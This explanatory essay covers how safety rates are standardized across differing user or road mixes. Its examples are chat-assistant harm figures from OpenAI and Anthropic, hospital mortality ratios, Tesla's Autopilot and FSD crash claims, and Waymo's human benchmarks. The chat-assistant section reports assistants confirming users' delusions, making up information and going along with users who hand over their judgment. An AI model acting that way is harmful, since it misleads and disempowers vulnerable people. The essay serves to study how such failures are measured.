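How much the problem of rare preventable events affects AI safety measurements depends on what evaluators count. Suicides or hospital visits among a chat assistant's users would be like hospital deaths, because most would have happened without the product, and a large change in its safety would barely change the total. But the assistant itself produces every harmful reply, whatever the user's circumstances, so a count of harmful replies is closer to the audits of errors in care that Lilford and Pronovost recommend in place of death rates. Such a count doesn't measure how many of the replies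 hurt anyone.

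## Comparing published harm rates of chat assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures about troubled users of their chat assistants. OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's weekly users and messages show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, for signs of *disempowerment*. This happens when conversations lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really theirs, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show whether it happened, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential for it, from none to severe.

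The Claude rates below come from the study and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Measure | Definition | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| | The same | Messages | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT: suicide | Explicit signs of possible planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
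| ChatGPT: emotional reliance | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| | The same | Messages | 0.03% |
| Claude: severe vulnerability | User in acute crisis, with badly impaired judgment | Conversations | 0.3% |
| Claude: severe attachment | User's sense of identity bound up with Claude | Conversations | 0.08% |
| Claude: severe reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | Conversations | 0.076% |
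| Claude: severe value judgment distortion | User systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | Conversations | 0.05% |
| Claude: severe action distortion | User leaves many decisions, across areas of life, to Claude | Conversations | 0.02% |

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Live traffic, autumn 2025 | Consumer conversations, 12–19 December 2025 |
| Exclusions | None stated | Purely technical use; users with malicious intent |

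### Distressed users and bad replies

Most of these figures count people in trouble, not mistakes by an assistant. A user who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan adds to OpenAI's 0.15% even if the reply is perfect. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Sharma and colleagues, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI can use that number to judge how much care the product needs, but it describes the mix of users and uses. A high figure may only mean that people in trouble turn to ChatGPT, though the product could also be attracting them or making their trouble worse.

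Of the Claude measures, only reality distortion depends mainly on what the assistant wrote. The severe grades for value judgment and action distortion depend on how much of their judgment users hand over to Claude. Anthropic describes people doing this voluntarily while Claude goes along with it. Both rates partly reflect Claude's behavior, since a better assistant would push back, but they would also rise if more users wanted to be told what to do.

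OpenAI reports bad replies only as percentage reductions, without starting rates. It estimates that a new version of GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% cut could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If 50 in every 100,000 messages show suicidal thinking, as OpenAI estimates, the first fall would leave 3.5 bad replies per 100,000 messages and the second 0.35.

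OpenAI does publish absolute scores on its tests. On more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the share of replies that met its guidelines rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary traffic either, because a test made from an old model's failures will exaggerate the improvement of almost any successor. Failures on the mental health test fell by 89%, compared with 65% in live traffic, and failures on the emotional reliance test fell by 94%, compared with about 80%. On suicide, where OpenAI already had tests, the reductions were similar, at 61% on the test and 65% in live traffic.

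### Why the figures do not line up

Emotional attachment is the closest the two companies come to measuring the same category. OpenAI finds possible signs of it in 0.15% of weekly users. For Claude, the figure is 0.08% of conversations if only severe attachment counts, about 0.3% with moderate cases added, and about 1% with mild ones. Claude's rate is therefore roughly half, twice or six times ChatGPT's, depending on the cut-off, and OpenAI's phrase "potentially heightened levels" is too vague to show which cut-off matches. Even with a shared definition of a bad reply, raters could disagree about which replies meet it. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

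Classifier errors matter more when the classifier is looking for something rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. Even if no messages showed such signs, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce the same estimate before any correction.

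The Claude study has a similar weakness. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the conversations, and over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. But a one-level error can still distort the severe rate, because moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe. If the model graded one in 20 moderate conversations as severe, those errors would account for about a quarter of the published severe rate.

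Published rates also differ in whether they count conversations or users. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week and one conversation in 300 involves a user in severe distress. The share of weekly users affected is 6.5% if those conversations are spread randomly across users, but 0.3% if they all come from a few people whose every conversation involves severe distress.

In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues used a cheaper model to screen out technical conversations before grading, but evidently kept them in the denominator. They found about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, which is 0.48% of 1.5 million, and the published rates for the two grades add up to the same 0.48%. Claude's rates therefore depend on how many programmers use the site. About 40% of the conversations involve software development, which has almost no disempowerment potential. If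 all of those users moved to a separate coding product, the rate of severe reality distortion would rise from 0.076% to about 0.13%, even if Claude's replies stayed the same.

A company cannot safely compare its product even with an earlier version. Among Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot say why. One explanation it offers is that only the mix of rated conversations changed. As models fail less often at ordinary tasks, people would send less feedback about those failures, so other kinds of feedback would make up a larger share of the total.

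### What each method of standardization needs

Even if an outside auditor solved these problems by grading every product's replies with one definition, one classifier and one unit, the products would still differ in their mix of users and uses. Direct standardization would require each product's failure rate in every stratum. Indirect standardization would require only each product's total failures and its mix, plus a set of reference rates. A developer might agree to publish a total and a mix but not a breakdown of which users its product fails.

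The published figures are not enough for either calculation. OpenAI gives part of a mix but no failure rates to go with it. Anthropic gives rates of moderate or severe disempowerment potential by subject, from near zero for software to about 8% for relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5% in the chart in its summary). But one conversation can count under several subjects, and the subjects' shares of traffic add up to well over 100%, so the subjects cannot serve as strata.

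The choice of method also depends on the question. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Indirectly Standardized Mortality Ratios* (Daignault and Saarela, 2017) suggests the direct method for judging how each hospital would care for the average population, and the indirect method for deciding how to allocate resources between hospitals. Similarly, a school choosing an assistant would want the direct method, with its own pupils as the standard population. A regulator deciding which company to inspect might prefer the indirect method, because it concerns the people who actually use each company's product.

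### Two identical products with different ratios

The invented example below shows how indirect standardization can go wrong. Products C and D behave identically. Both are better than the reference on ordinary turns and worse on distress-related ones, but distress-related turns make up eight times as large a share of D's traffic as of C's.

| | Reference | Product C | Product D |
|---|---|---|---|
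| Harmful replies per 100,000 ordinary turns | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 distress-related turns | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Share of turns that are distress-related | – | 0.5% | 4% |
| Observed failures per 100,000 turns | – | 12.5 | 64.8 |
| Expected failures per 100,000 turns | – | 15.0 | 49.6 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.83 | 1.31 |
| Directly standardized rate, 98/2 mix | 29.8 | 34.9 | 34.9 |

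The indirect method makes C look 17% better than the reference and D 31% worse. Direct standardization to a mix of 98% ordinary and 2% distress-related turns gives both the same harm rate, 17% higher than the reference's.

The reason is that the observed-to-expected ratio is itself a weighted average. With rₛ for the product's failure rate in stratum s, qₛ for the reference rate and eₛ for the product's expected failures there:

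Ratio = Σ eₛ × (rₛ ÷ qₛ) ÷ Σ eₛ

Both products fail half as often as the reference on ordinary turns and 1.5 times as often on distress-related turns. The formula averages these two ratios, weighting each by that turn type's share of the product's expected failures. Ordinary turns account for 67% of expected failures for C but only 19% for D, so the average is 0.83 for C and 1.31 for D.

Both ratios are correct. C's users got 17% fewer harmful replies than the reference product would have given them, and D's users got 31% more. But these ratios don't show that C is safer than D. The statistician Udny Yule warned in 1934 that indirect standardization "is only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations" (quoted by Roessler and colleagues). Here, each product can safely be compared only with the reference.

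### When the ratios give a valid ranking

Ranking products by their observed-to-expected ratios is safe if they all have the same mix, or if each product's failure rate is a constant multiple of the reference rate across strata. For example, a product that fails 20% less often than the reference with every kind of user has a ratio of 0.80 whatever its mix. A constant ratio between the products' own failure rates is not enough. C and D have the same failure rates in both strata, but their observed-to-expected ratios differ.

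Takahashi, Okada and colleagues (2007), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition of Comparability for Using Standardized Mortality Ratio*, showed exactly when the indirect ratio equals its direct counterpart, which is the product's rate on the reference mix divided by the reference's own rate. With two strata, either the product's mix must match the reference mix, or the product's rates must be the same multiple of the reference's rates in both strata. With more strata, the mixes can also differ if switching from one to the other would change the product's failures and the reference's failures by the same proportion.

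The second condition is awkward to use because checking for a constant multiple requires each product's stratum rates, and anyone who has reliable stratum rates can standardize directly. An auditor with only totals should start by comparing the mixes, which is easier.

### How much it matters in real data

Takahashi and colleagues compared the indirect and direct ratios for deaths from biliary tract cancer in the towns and villages of Ibaraki Prefecture, Japan. In most places the two nearly agreed. For men in the city of Mito, both were 0.86. For men in the village of Satomi, the indirect ratio was 1.59 and the direct ratio was 2.47. But Satomi had only about 2,200 men and fewer than one such death a year, so neither figure is very reliable.

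Hospitals offer a better test. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) starts with two invented hospitals that match each other in death rate for urgent patients and for non-urgent patients, yet have mortality ratios of 136 and 61. The researchers then looked for the same problem in 61 Dutch hospitals.

The conditions for a safe ranking did not hold. In 19 of 50 diagnosis groups, the effect of urgent admission on the risk of death varied between hospitals, and the share of urgent patients ranged from 38% to 76%. Yet when Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios as if every hospital had the average share of urgent patients, they changed by only 0.72 points on average, and the same hospitals remained significantly high or low.

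Giving every hospital the average mix of patients' other illnesses made more difference. Eight hospitals changed category, though seven moved by four points or less. The eighth went from 95 to 123 and fell from 23rd place to 57th. The researchers varied only two of the model's nine risk factors, one at a time, so they may have understated the total effect.

This is fairly reassuring about general hospitals, which treat broadly similar patients, but less so about chat assistants. The Dutch hospitals' shares of urgent patients differed by at most a factor of two, while C and D differ by a factor of eight, and a coding assistant and a companion app could plausibly differ by more. Pouw and colleagues found that the ratios changed more when the mixes differed more. When they gave each hospital the illness mix of one other hospital instead of the average mix, 35 of the 61 changed category with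 at least one of the substitutes. They suggest comparing hospitals only with others that treat similar patients, which for AI products would mean comparing companion apps with other companion apps.

### Where the reference rates come from

Roessler and colleagues propose five requirements for a fair measure of hospital performance. The measure should rise whenever a hospital's death rate for any group of its patients rises. It should not depend on the hospital's mix of patients or on its size. Hospitals that perform equally well should get equal scores, and a hospital that is at least as good for every group, and better for one, should always rank higher. The observed-to-expected ratio meets the requirements on rising death rates and on size if the reference rates come from outside the comparison, but it meets none of the five if they come from the hospitals being compared. Roessler and colleagues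 do not offer a measure that meets all five.

One of their invented examples shows how much the reference rates matter. Two hospitals each lose 10% of their patients in one group. In a second group, the first hospital loses 20% and the other loses 15%, so the first is worse. But if the reference rate for the first group is above 14%, the worse hospital gets the better ratio.

Reference rates from the products' own pooled traffic would be the easiest to obtain, but they would favour a dominant product with a high failure rate. Suppose one assistant handles 90% of all distress-related turns and gives 1,500 harmful replies per 100,000, while its competitors give 500. The pooled rate is 1,400, so the dominant assistant's ratio for those turns is only 1.07. Measured against its competitors alone, it would be 3. Roessler and colleagues recommend outside reference rates, especially when there are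 few hospitals or when one of them treats nearly all the patients of some kind, and both descriptions fit the market for chat assistants.

### Standardizing by risk

Direct standardization avoids these problems but fails when a stratum is empty. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) compares two invented hospitals. One admits no children, and its death rates for adults and the elderly are 20% higher than the other's. Children make up a quarter of the standard mix. If the calculation skips them, the worse hospital looks 20% better. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one makes it look 7% worse, which is still wrong. Pouw and colleagues had called direct standardization "practically impossible" with many risk factors, partly because strata can be empty.

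Nicholl and colleagues' solution is to group patients by risk instead of by characteristics:

1. Fit one regression model to all the hospitals' patients together and use it to predict each patient's risk of death.
2. Divide the patients into about ten bands of predicted risk, each with roughly the same number of deaths.
3. Calculate each hospital's actual death rate in each band.
4. Combine the ten rates, weighting each by the band's share of all patients.

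A hospital may have no 85-year-old women with planned admissions for a certain disease, but it will almost certainly have somebody at a similar level of risk. Nicholl and colleagues tried the method on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients. Two of the eight worst hospitals by conventional direct standardization were not among the worst 40 by the new method. The new results were very close to the ordinary indirect ratios, which fits the Dutch finding that the indirect method causes few problems among similar hospitals. The researchers say they do not know how different the patient mixes must be before the indirect ratio becomes unacceptable.

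An auditor could apply the method to chat assistants by predicting the risk of a harmful reply from the user's messages alone. Using the assistant's reply as well would adjust away the differences between assistants that the auditor wants to measure. Even with risk bands, scores can still depend on the mix of questions each assistant receives. Suppose medical and legal questions carry the same average risk across products and fall in the same band, but one developer's model is good at medicine and bad at law. Two copies of that model would get different scores if one received more legal questions. Nicholl and colleagues think the choice of risk model probably matters more than the method of standardization. Nobody yet has a model of conversational risk as well tested as the hospital ones.

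### Choosing the standard mix

As with the coding agents, which of two products has the lower failure rate can depend on the standard mix, even under direct standardization. Compared with a product that performs exactly like the reference, product C has 5 fewer failures per 100,000 ordinary turns and 500 more per 100,000 distress-related turns. Their standardized rates are equal when distress-related turns make up 5 ÷ (5 + 500), or about 1%, of the standard mix. C has the lower rate only when the share is smaller than that.

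| Standard mix: share of distress-related turns | Product C | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| 0.5% | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| 2% | 34.9 | 29.8 |
| 4% | 64.8 | 49.6 |

The top row uses a real figure for the share of distress: OpenAI's three message categories add up to at most 0.09% of ChatGPT's messages. With that share, C fails 42% less often than the reference. This result deserves little weight because OpenAI's categories are narrow. Adding grief, loneliness or ordinary depression would raise the share of distress and probably lower the failure rate within it. Whoever sets the standard mix must therefore also define the strata.

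There is no obvious authority to set the standard mix for AI products. C's developer would benefit from proposing its own mix, with 0.5% distress traffic, and a competitor could propose D's with equal justification. For hospitals, the natural standard is all the patients in the country, which Nicholl and colleagues use. The equivalent for assistants is all traffic on all products, but that would mostly reproduce the mix of the largest product. Giving every product equal weight would make a small companion app count as much as ChatGPT. Daignault and Saarela describe the same choice for hospital reference rates, which can reflect either the care of the average hospital or the care that the average patient receives.

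A regulator or standards body could fix a mix for headline comparisons, preferably before anyone knows which products it favours. Buyers have less need for an official mix, because a school or health service could apply its own if developers published their stratum rates under shared definitions. A reader comparing C with the reference would then only have to decide whether distress was likely to make up more than 1% of use.

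## Tesla's driver-assistance crash rates and the kind of road driven

Standardization needs a failure rate for each stratum, but companies often publish only a total. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures for Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. It reported the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on, and the same figure for manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It didn't publish crash counts, mileages or a breakdown by type of road. The average distance between crashes was much longer with Autopilot on, but drivers used it mostly on freeways, where there are generally fewer crashes per mile.

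In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of the difference came from the type of road. The study compared driving with Autopilot (Level 2 on the car industry's scale of automation) to driving with active safety features alone (Level 1). Over the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower on average, or 10% lower after adjusting for road type.

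### Recovering two rates from one total

Goodall took the missing information from two other studies. Researchers at MIT had followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, mostly around Boston. Roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of the distance driven on Autopilot and 30% of the distance driven manually. A larger US study had recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, 2.01 times the freeway rate.

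If R is the published crash rate, p the share of miles on freeways and k the ratio of 2.01, the freeway rate r follows from the weighted average:

R = p × r + (1 − p) × k × r, so r = R ÷ (p + (1 − p) × k)

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. With 93% of its miles on freeways and a crash rate 2.01 times as high on other roads, that works out to 22.3 on freeways and about 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall then applied direct standardization, using the larger study's mix of 28% freeway miles. This raised Autopilot's rate to 38.6 and the manual rate from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's rate that quarter was therefore 22% lower than the manual rate, compared with 51% lower before the adjustment. In two of the 11 quarters, Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher than the manual one.

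The method assumes that the same k holds for Autopilot and for manual driving. It therefore gives Autopilot the same relative advantage on every kind of road, and could not detect a system that was good on freeways and bad on city streets. The result is also sensitive to k, as the formula shows when other values replace 2.01:

| Crashes per mile off freeways, relative to freeways | Autopilot's crash rate compared with manual driving |
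|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% lower |
| 2.01 (Goodall's value) | 10% lower |
| 2.3 | Equal |
| 3.5 | 33% higher |

Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, whereas Goodall's ratio comes from a broader category of crashes that seemed the closest match. The lowest value, 0.9, is the larger study's ratio for airbag crashes alone, but that study recorded only about nine of them. The highest, 3.5, comes from Tesla's own figures for manual driving in North America in 2025. It is probably too high for Goodall's purpose because some roads with a 55-mile-per-hour limit are not freeways. Road type clearly explains much of Autopilot's apparent advantage, but these data are not enough to tell whether any of it was real.

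Drivers under 25 crash more than twice as often per mile as the average driver. They make up 12% of licensed US drivers, but were only 0.7% of Tesla owners in a survey of 424. Reweighting Tesla's drivers to the national age mix raised their crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment affects only comparisons with the general public, because Goodall had to use the same ages for Autopilot and manual driving.

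In January 2023, Tesla merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, and revised its past crash rates. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that the merged rate was close to the old rate for driving without the features. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 with the features and 102.2 without, and the merged rate was 101.6. Emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive, so most manual miles should have been driven with the features, and the merged rate should have been closer to the lower figure. In seven of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both old rates, which is impossible for a weighted average unless the underlying data also changed. Tesla said it had removed duplicate crashes and invalid mileage records. The revision made manual driving in the first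 quarter of 2021 look 4.7 times as dangerous as Autopilot, up from 2.0 times.

### The claim of seven times fewer crashes

In November 2025 Tesla switched to reporting on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that also handles city streets but still needs an attentive driver. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), cars using FSD in North America travelled about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of about 700,000. Tesla left out Autopilot, whose highway miles had made the earlier figures look better, and reported highways separately from other roads.

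Reuters (2026) found that the comparison still counted Tesla crashes only when an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the US average counted crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician, recalculated an earlier claim that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes. Counting airbag crashes for both groups reduced that figure to about three. The same correction would reduce the newer claim of seven to a little over two. The average Tesla is also 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so part of FSD's apparent advantage comes from safety features that most new cars have.

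Koopman (2025), an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the right comparison for someone deciding whether to turn FSD on is a Tesla with FSD off. On highways, that comparison reduces FSD's advantage to 1.8 times, before accounting for the other problems. Koopman also questions Tesla's separate US averages for highways and other roads. Tesla explains that the government data have no comparable split, so it divided the national rate using the pattern in its own manually driven cars. Goodall made the same kind of assumption, but in the other direction.

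Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, it argues that towed-vehicle crashes are the government data that most closely match the severity of its major collisions, although Reuters points out that the same database identifies airbag crashes. Tesla also calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the "most direct and statistically valid" one and treats the US average as supporting evidence. Tesla and Koopman therefore both prefer the comparison with manually driven Teslas, but Tesla's headline claim of seven times fewer collisions uses the US average.

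### Both methods applied to European data

Tesla's European figures do use the better baseline. Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, reports collisions in five countries from 10 April to 26 July 2026, for FSD and for manually driven Teslas with active safety features:

| | Highways | Other roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD: collisions | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| FSD: million km | 41.9 | 23.8 | 65.7 |
| Manual: collisions | 88 | 368 | 456 |
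| Manual: million km | 429.3 | 514.5 | 943.8 |
| Manual: collisions per million km | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.483 |

The crude crash rate for manual driving is 5.3 times the rate for FSD. But highways made up 64% of the FSD distance and only 45% of the manual distance.

Indirect standardization applies the manual rates to FSD's distances to calculate the expected number of collisions, which is 41.9 × 0.205 + 23.8 × 0.715, or 25.6. FSD had 6, so its observed-to-expected ratio is 0.23. Inverted to match Tesla's presentation, that is 4.3 times fewer collisions than expected.

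Direct standardization applies FSD's rates to the mix of roads driven manually. FSD's rate is zero on highways and 0.252 collisions per million km on ordinary roads, which gives 0.137 overall. The manual rate is 3.5 times that. The direct ratio is lower because it gives more weight to ordinary roads, where the manual rate was 2.8 times FSD's.

Six collisions are so few that one more on an ordinary road would have cut the direct figure from 3.5 to 3.0. Even if the manual rates were known exactly, chance alone would give the indirect figure a 95% interval from about 2 to 12. Intervals for directly standardized rates are harder to calculate when events are rare. Tesla's crude ratio was 3.5 in June, based on three collisions in the Netherlands. By 24 August it was 4.1, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). The totals by then included six more FSD collisions,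 three of them on highways, after only 36 million more km.

There are far more data from North America. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its application for wider European approval, reports major collisions from January to October 2025 on four classes of road. The table shows how many times higher the collision rate is for manual driving than for driving with assistance, as calculated by each method. The direct method uses the mix of roads in manual driving as its standard.

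| Data | FSD collisions | Crude | Indirect (95% interval) | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, to 26 July 2026 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.3 (2.0–12) | 3.5 |
| Europe, to 24 August 2026 | 12 | 4.1 | 3.4 (1.9–6.5) | 3.1 |
| North America, 2025 | 382 | 2.5 | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) | 1.9 |

With hundreds of collisions, the two methods nearly agree, and FSD has about half the collision rate of manual driving. Finer strata also make the comparison a little more accurate. If the North American data distinguished only highways from other roads, the indirect figure would be 2.1, because a smaller share of FSD's non-highway miles are on residential streets, where collisions are most frequent. The European totals have only those two strata, so they may make FSD look slightly safer than it is for the same reason.

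Regulators also had other evidence. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, checked Tesla's data and statistics and ran more than 3,000 hours of its own tests, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Tesla had also driven about a million miles in Europe with trained staff and reported no collisions due to FSD's performance. At their 2025 collision rates, ordinary European Tesla drivers would have had only about one collision, major or minor, over the same distance and mix of roads. A system no safer than those drivers would have had none about a third of the time. A Swedish official told Reuters that regulators there "look beyond headline figures" (*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026).

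### Who turns the system on, and when

Drivers choose when to use FSD, and road type explains only part of that choice. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these could influence when people turn the system on. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too and reportedly makes FSD switch off, so the miles driven in glare then count as manual driving.

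Suppose, using invented numbers, that difficult miles are five times as dangerous as easy ones on every class of road, whether a person or FSD is driving. If 30% of manual miles and 5% of FSD miles are difficult, the manual crash rate will be 1.8 times the FSD rate even though FSD has no effect on safety. Drivers would have to avoid using FSD in difficult conditions very consistently to produce that gap, so selective use may not explain all of the twofold difference in North America. Tesla has not published the data needed to check this.

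One of Tesla's own results suggests that drivers' choices about when to use FSD can strongly affect its measured crash rate. Cars using FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while manually driven cars had 528 in 106 million. The rate with FSD was 99% lower, compared with 52% lower for minor collisions in all highway driving. It seems more likely that people make the most awkward or urgent lane changes themselves than that FSD is exceptionally good at changing lanes. Goodall cites evidence that drivers often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit.

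The FSD and manual groups may also differ in their drivers and cars. People who pay for FSD may be more careful, or live where the roads are better. In the lane-change study, Tesla limited both groups to cars with its Hardware 4 computer whose owners had enabled FSD. For the fleet-wide collision rates, it mentions the hardware limit only for the FSD group, so the manual group probably includes older cars. Applying the lane-change study's limits to both groups in the collision rates would be a simple improvement.

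### Crashes just after the driver takes over

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the preceding five seconds. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. If FSD steers into a dangerous situation and the driver takes control ten seconds before the impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

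Reclassifying a manual crash as an FSD crash changes the FSD rate much more than the manual rate, because FSD has far fewer crashes. In North America, moving about 350 of the 12,668 manual collisions to FSD would erase FSD's advantage after adjustment for road type. That is less than 3% of the manual collisions, but it would nearly double FSD's 382. It seems unlikely that almost as many FSD-related collisions happen between 5 and 30 seconds after a takeover as during FSD driving and the first five seconds combined. Extending the window from five seconds to 30 would therefore probably shrink the advantage without removing it.

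A 30-second window also introduces bias, because it can count crashes that FSD did not cause. A driver who leaves the freeway, turns FSD off and hits a parked car 20 seconds later may be solely at fault. Including such cases is acceptable under NHTSA's rule, which is meant to give early warning of defects. If Tesla published the number of collisions by seconds since FSD was last on, readers could see how much the cut-off matters.

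AI Incident Database's *A Closer Inspection of Tesla's Autopilot Safety Statistics* (2018) proposes comparing cars that have the system with other cars, counting every mile driven whether or not the system is on. This removes the need for a cut-off, because a crash after a takeover counts in the equipped cars' total however long the delay. The comparison also no longer depends on which miles drivers choose for the system. Tesla counted miles this way in an early claim about Autopilot and fatal crashes.

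The drawback is that a little-used system barely affects the overall crash rate. If FSD halved the crash rate on a tenth of otherwise similar miles, the overall rate would fall by only 5%, and differences between owners could easily hide that. Koopman roughly estimates that the average equipped US car had driven at most 2,200 miles on FSD in its lifetime. Driverless taxis do not have this problem because no driver chooses when to take over.

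Outsiders cannot make either comparison from public records because NHTSA collects crash reports without mileage. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators asked the agency to require companies to report mileage and road type, along with the data and methods behind their safety claims.

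## Waymo's crash record against a reweighted human benchmark

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis. It publishes its mileage voluntarily, and since late 2024 it has also published how many miles its cars drive in each small area of the map. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that they knew of no other developer that had done so by the end of 2025.

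Outsiders can therefore calculate Waymo's crash rate, but they need a human rate to compare it with. Waymo's cars spend more of their time in dense districts and late at night than private cars do, and human drivers crash more often in those places and at those hours. Waymo's researchers estimate how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo's cars and, in the newest study, at the same hours. They call this a *dynamic benchmark* because it changes as the fleet's driving changes.

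### Human crash rates, cell by cell

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. If hₛ is the number of human crashes per mile in cell s, and mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drives there, then:

Benchmark = Σ mₛ × hₛ ÷ Σ mₛ

This is indirect standardization, with map cells as strata and human drivers as the reference. Multiplying the benchmark by Waymo's total mileage gives the number of crashes expected at human crash rates. The table shows an invented example with two cells.

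| | Residential cell | Downtown cell | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles (millions) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human crashes | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Robotaxi miles (millions) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected robotaxi crashes | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The benchmark is 20 crashes ÷ 4 million miles, or 5 crashes per million miles, compared with an unadjusted human average of 2.8. If the robotaxis had 8 crashes, their rate of 2 per million miles would be 29% below the human average and 60% below the benchmark.

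Chen and colleagues took data on human crashes from 2022 police records in Arizona and California, and human mileage from a federal database of traffic on individual roads. Waymo's location records covered 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. The study covers passenger vehicles on *surface streets*, meaning all roads except freeways. Only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles fell in cells without human mileage, so the human benchmark could be reweighted to match nearly all of Waymo's driving.

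The federal database leaves out small local streets, so the researchers scaled up the traffic on larger roads to match county totals. This probably makes the human crash rate look too high in residential cells and too low in commercial ones. Waymo drives more in commercial areas, so the error may make its record look slightly worse by comparison.

The human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. According to Waymo's safety page, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make an average fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

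Chen and colleagues estimated the benchmark's uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which resamples the human crashes. They gave each crash a random count from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so some crashes dropped out and others counted twice or more. They recalculated the benchmark 1,000 times and took the middle 90% of the results as the interval. This interval covers chance variation in human crashes but not errors in the traffic estimates or crash locations.

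### How much place and hour matter

The table shows the benchmark divided by the unadjusted human rate for each county. A value of 1.38 means people would crash 38% more often if they drove where Waymo does.

| Crash outcome | San Francisco | Maricopa (Phoenix) | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
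| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The adjustment raised the benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The figures for deaths are the least certain, with a 90% interval of 0.88 to 1.34 in San Francisco.

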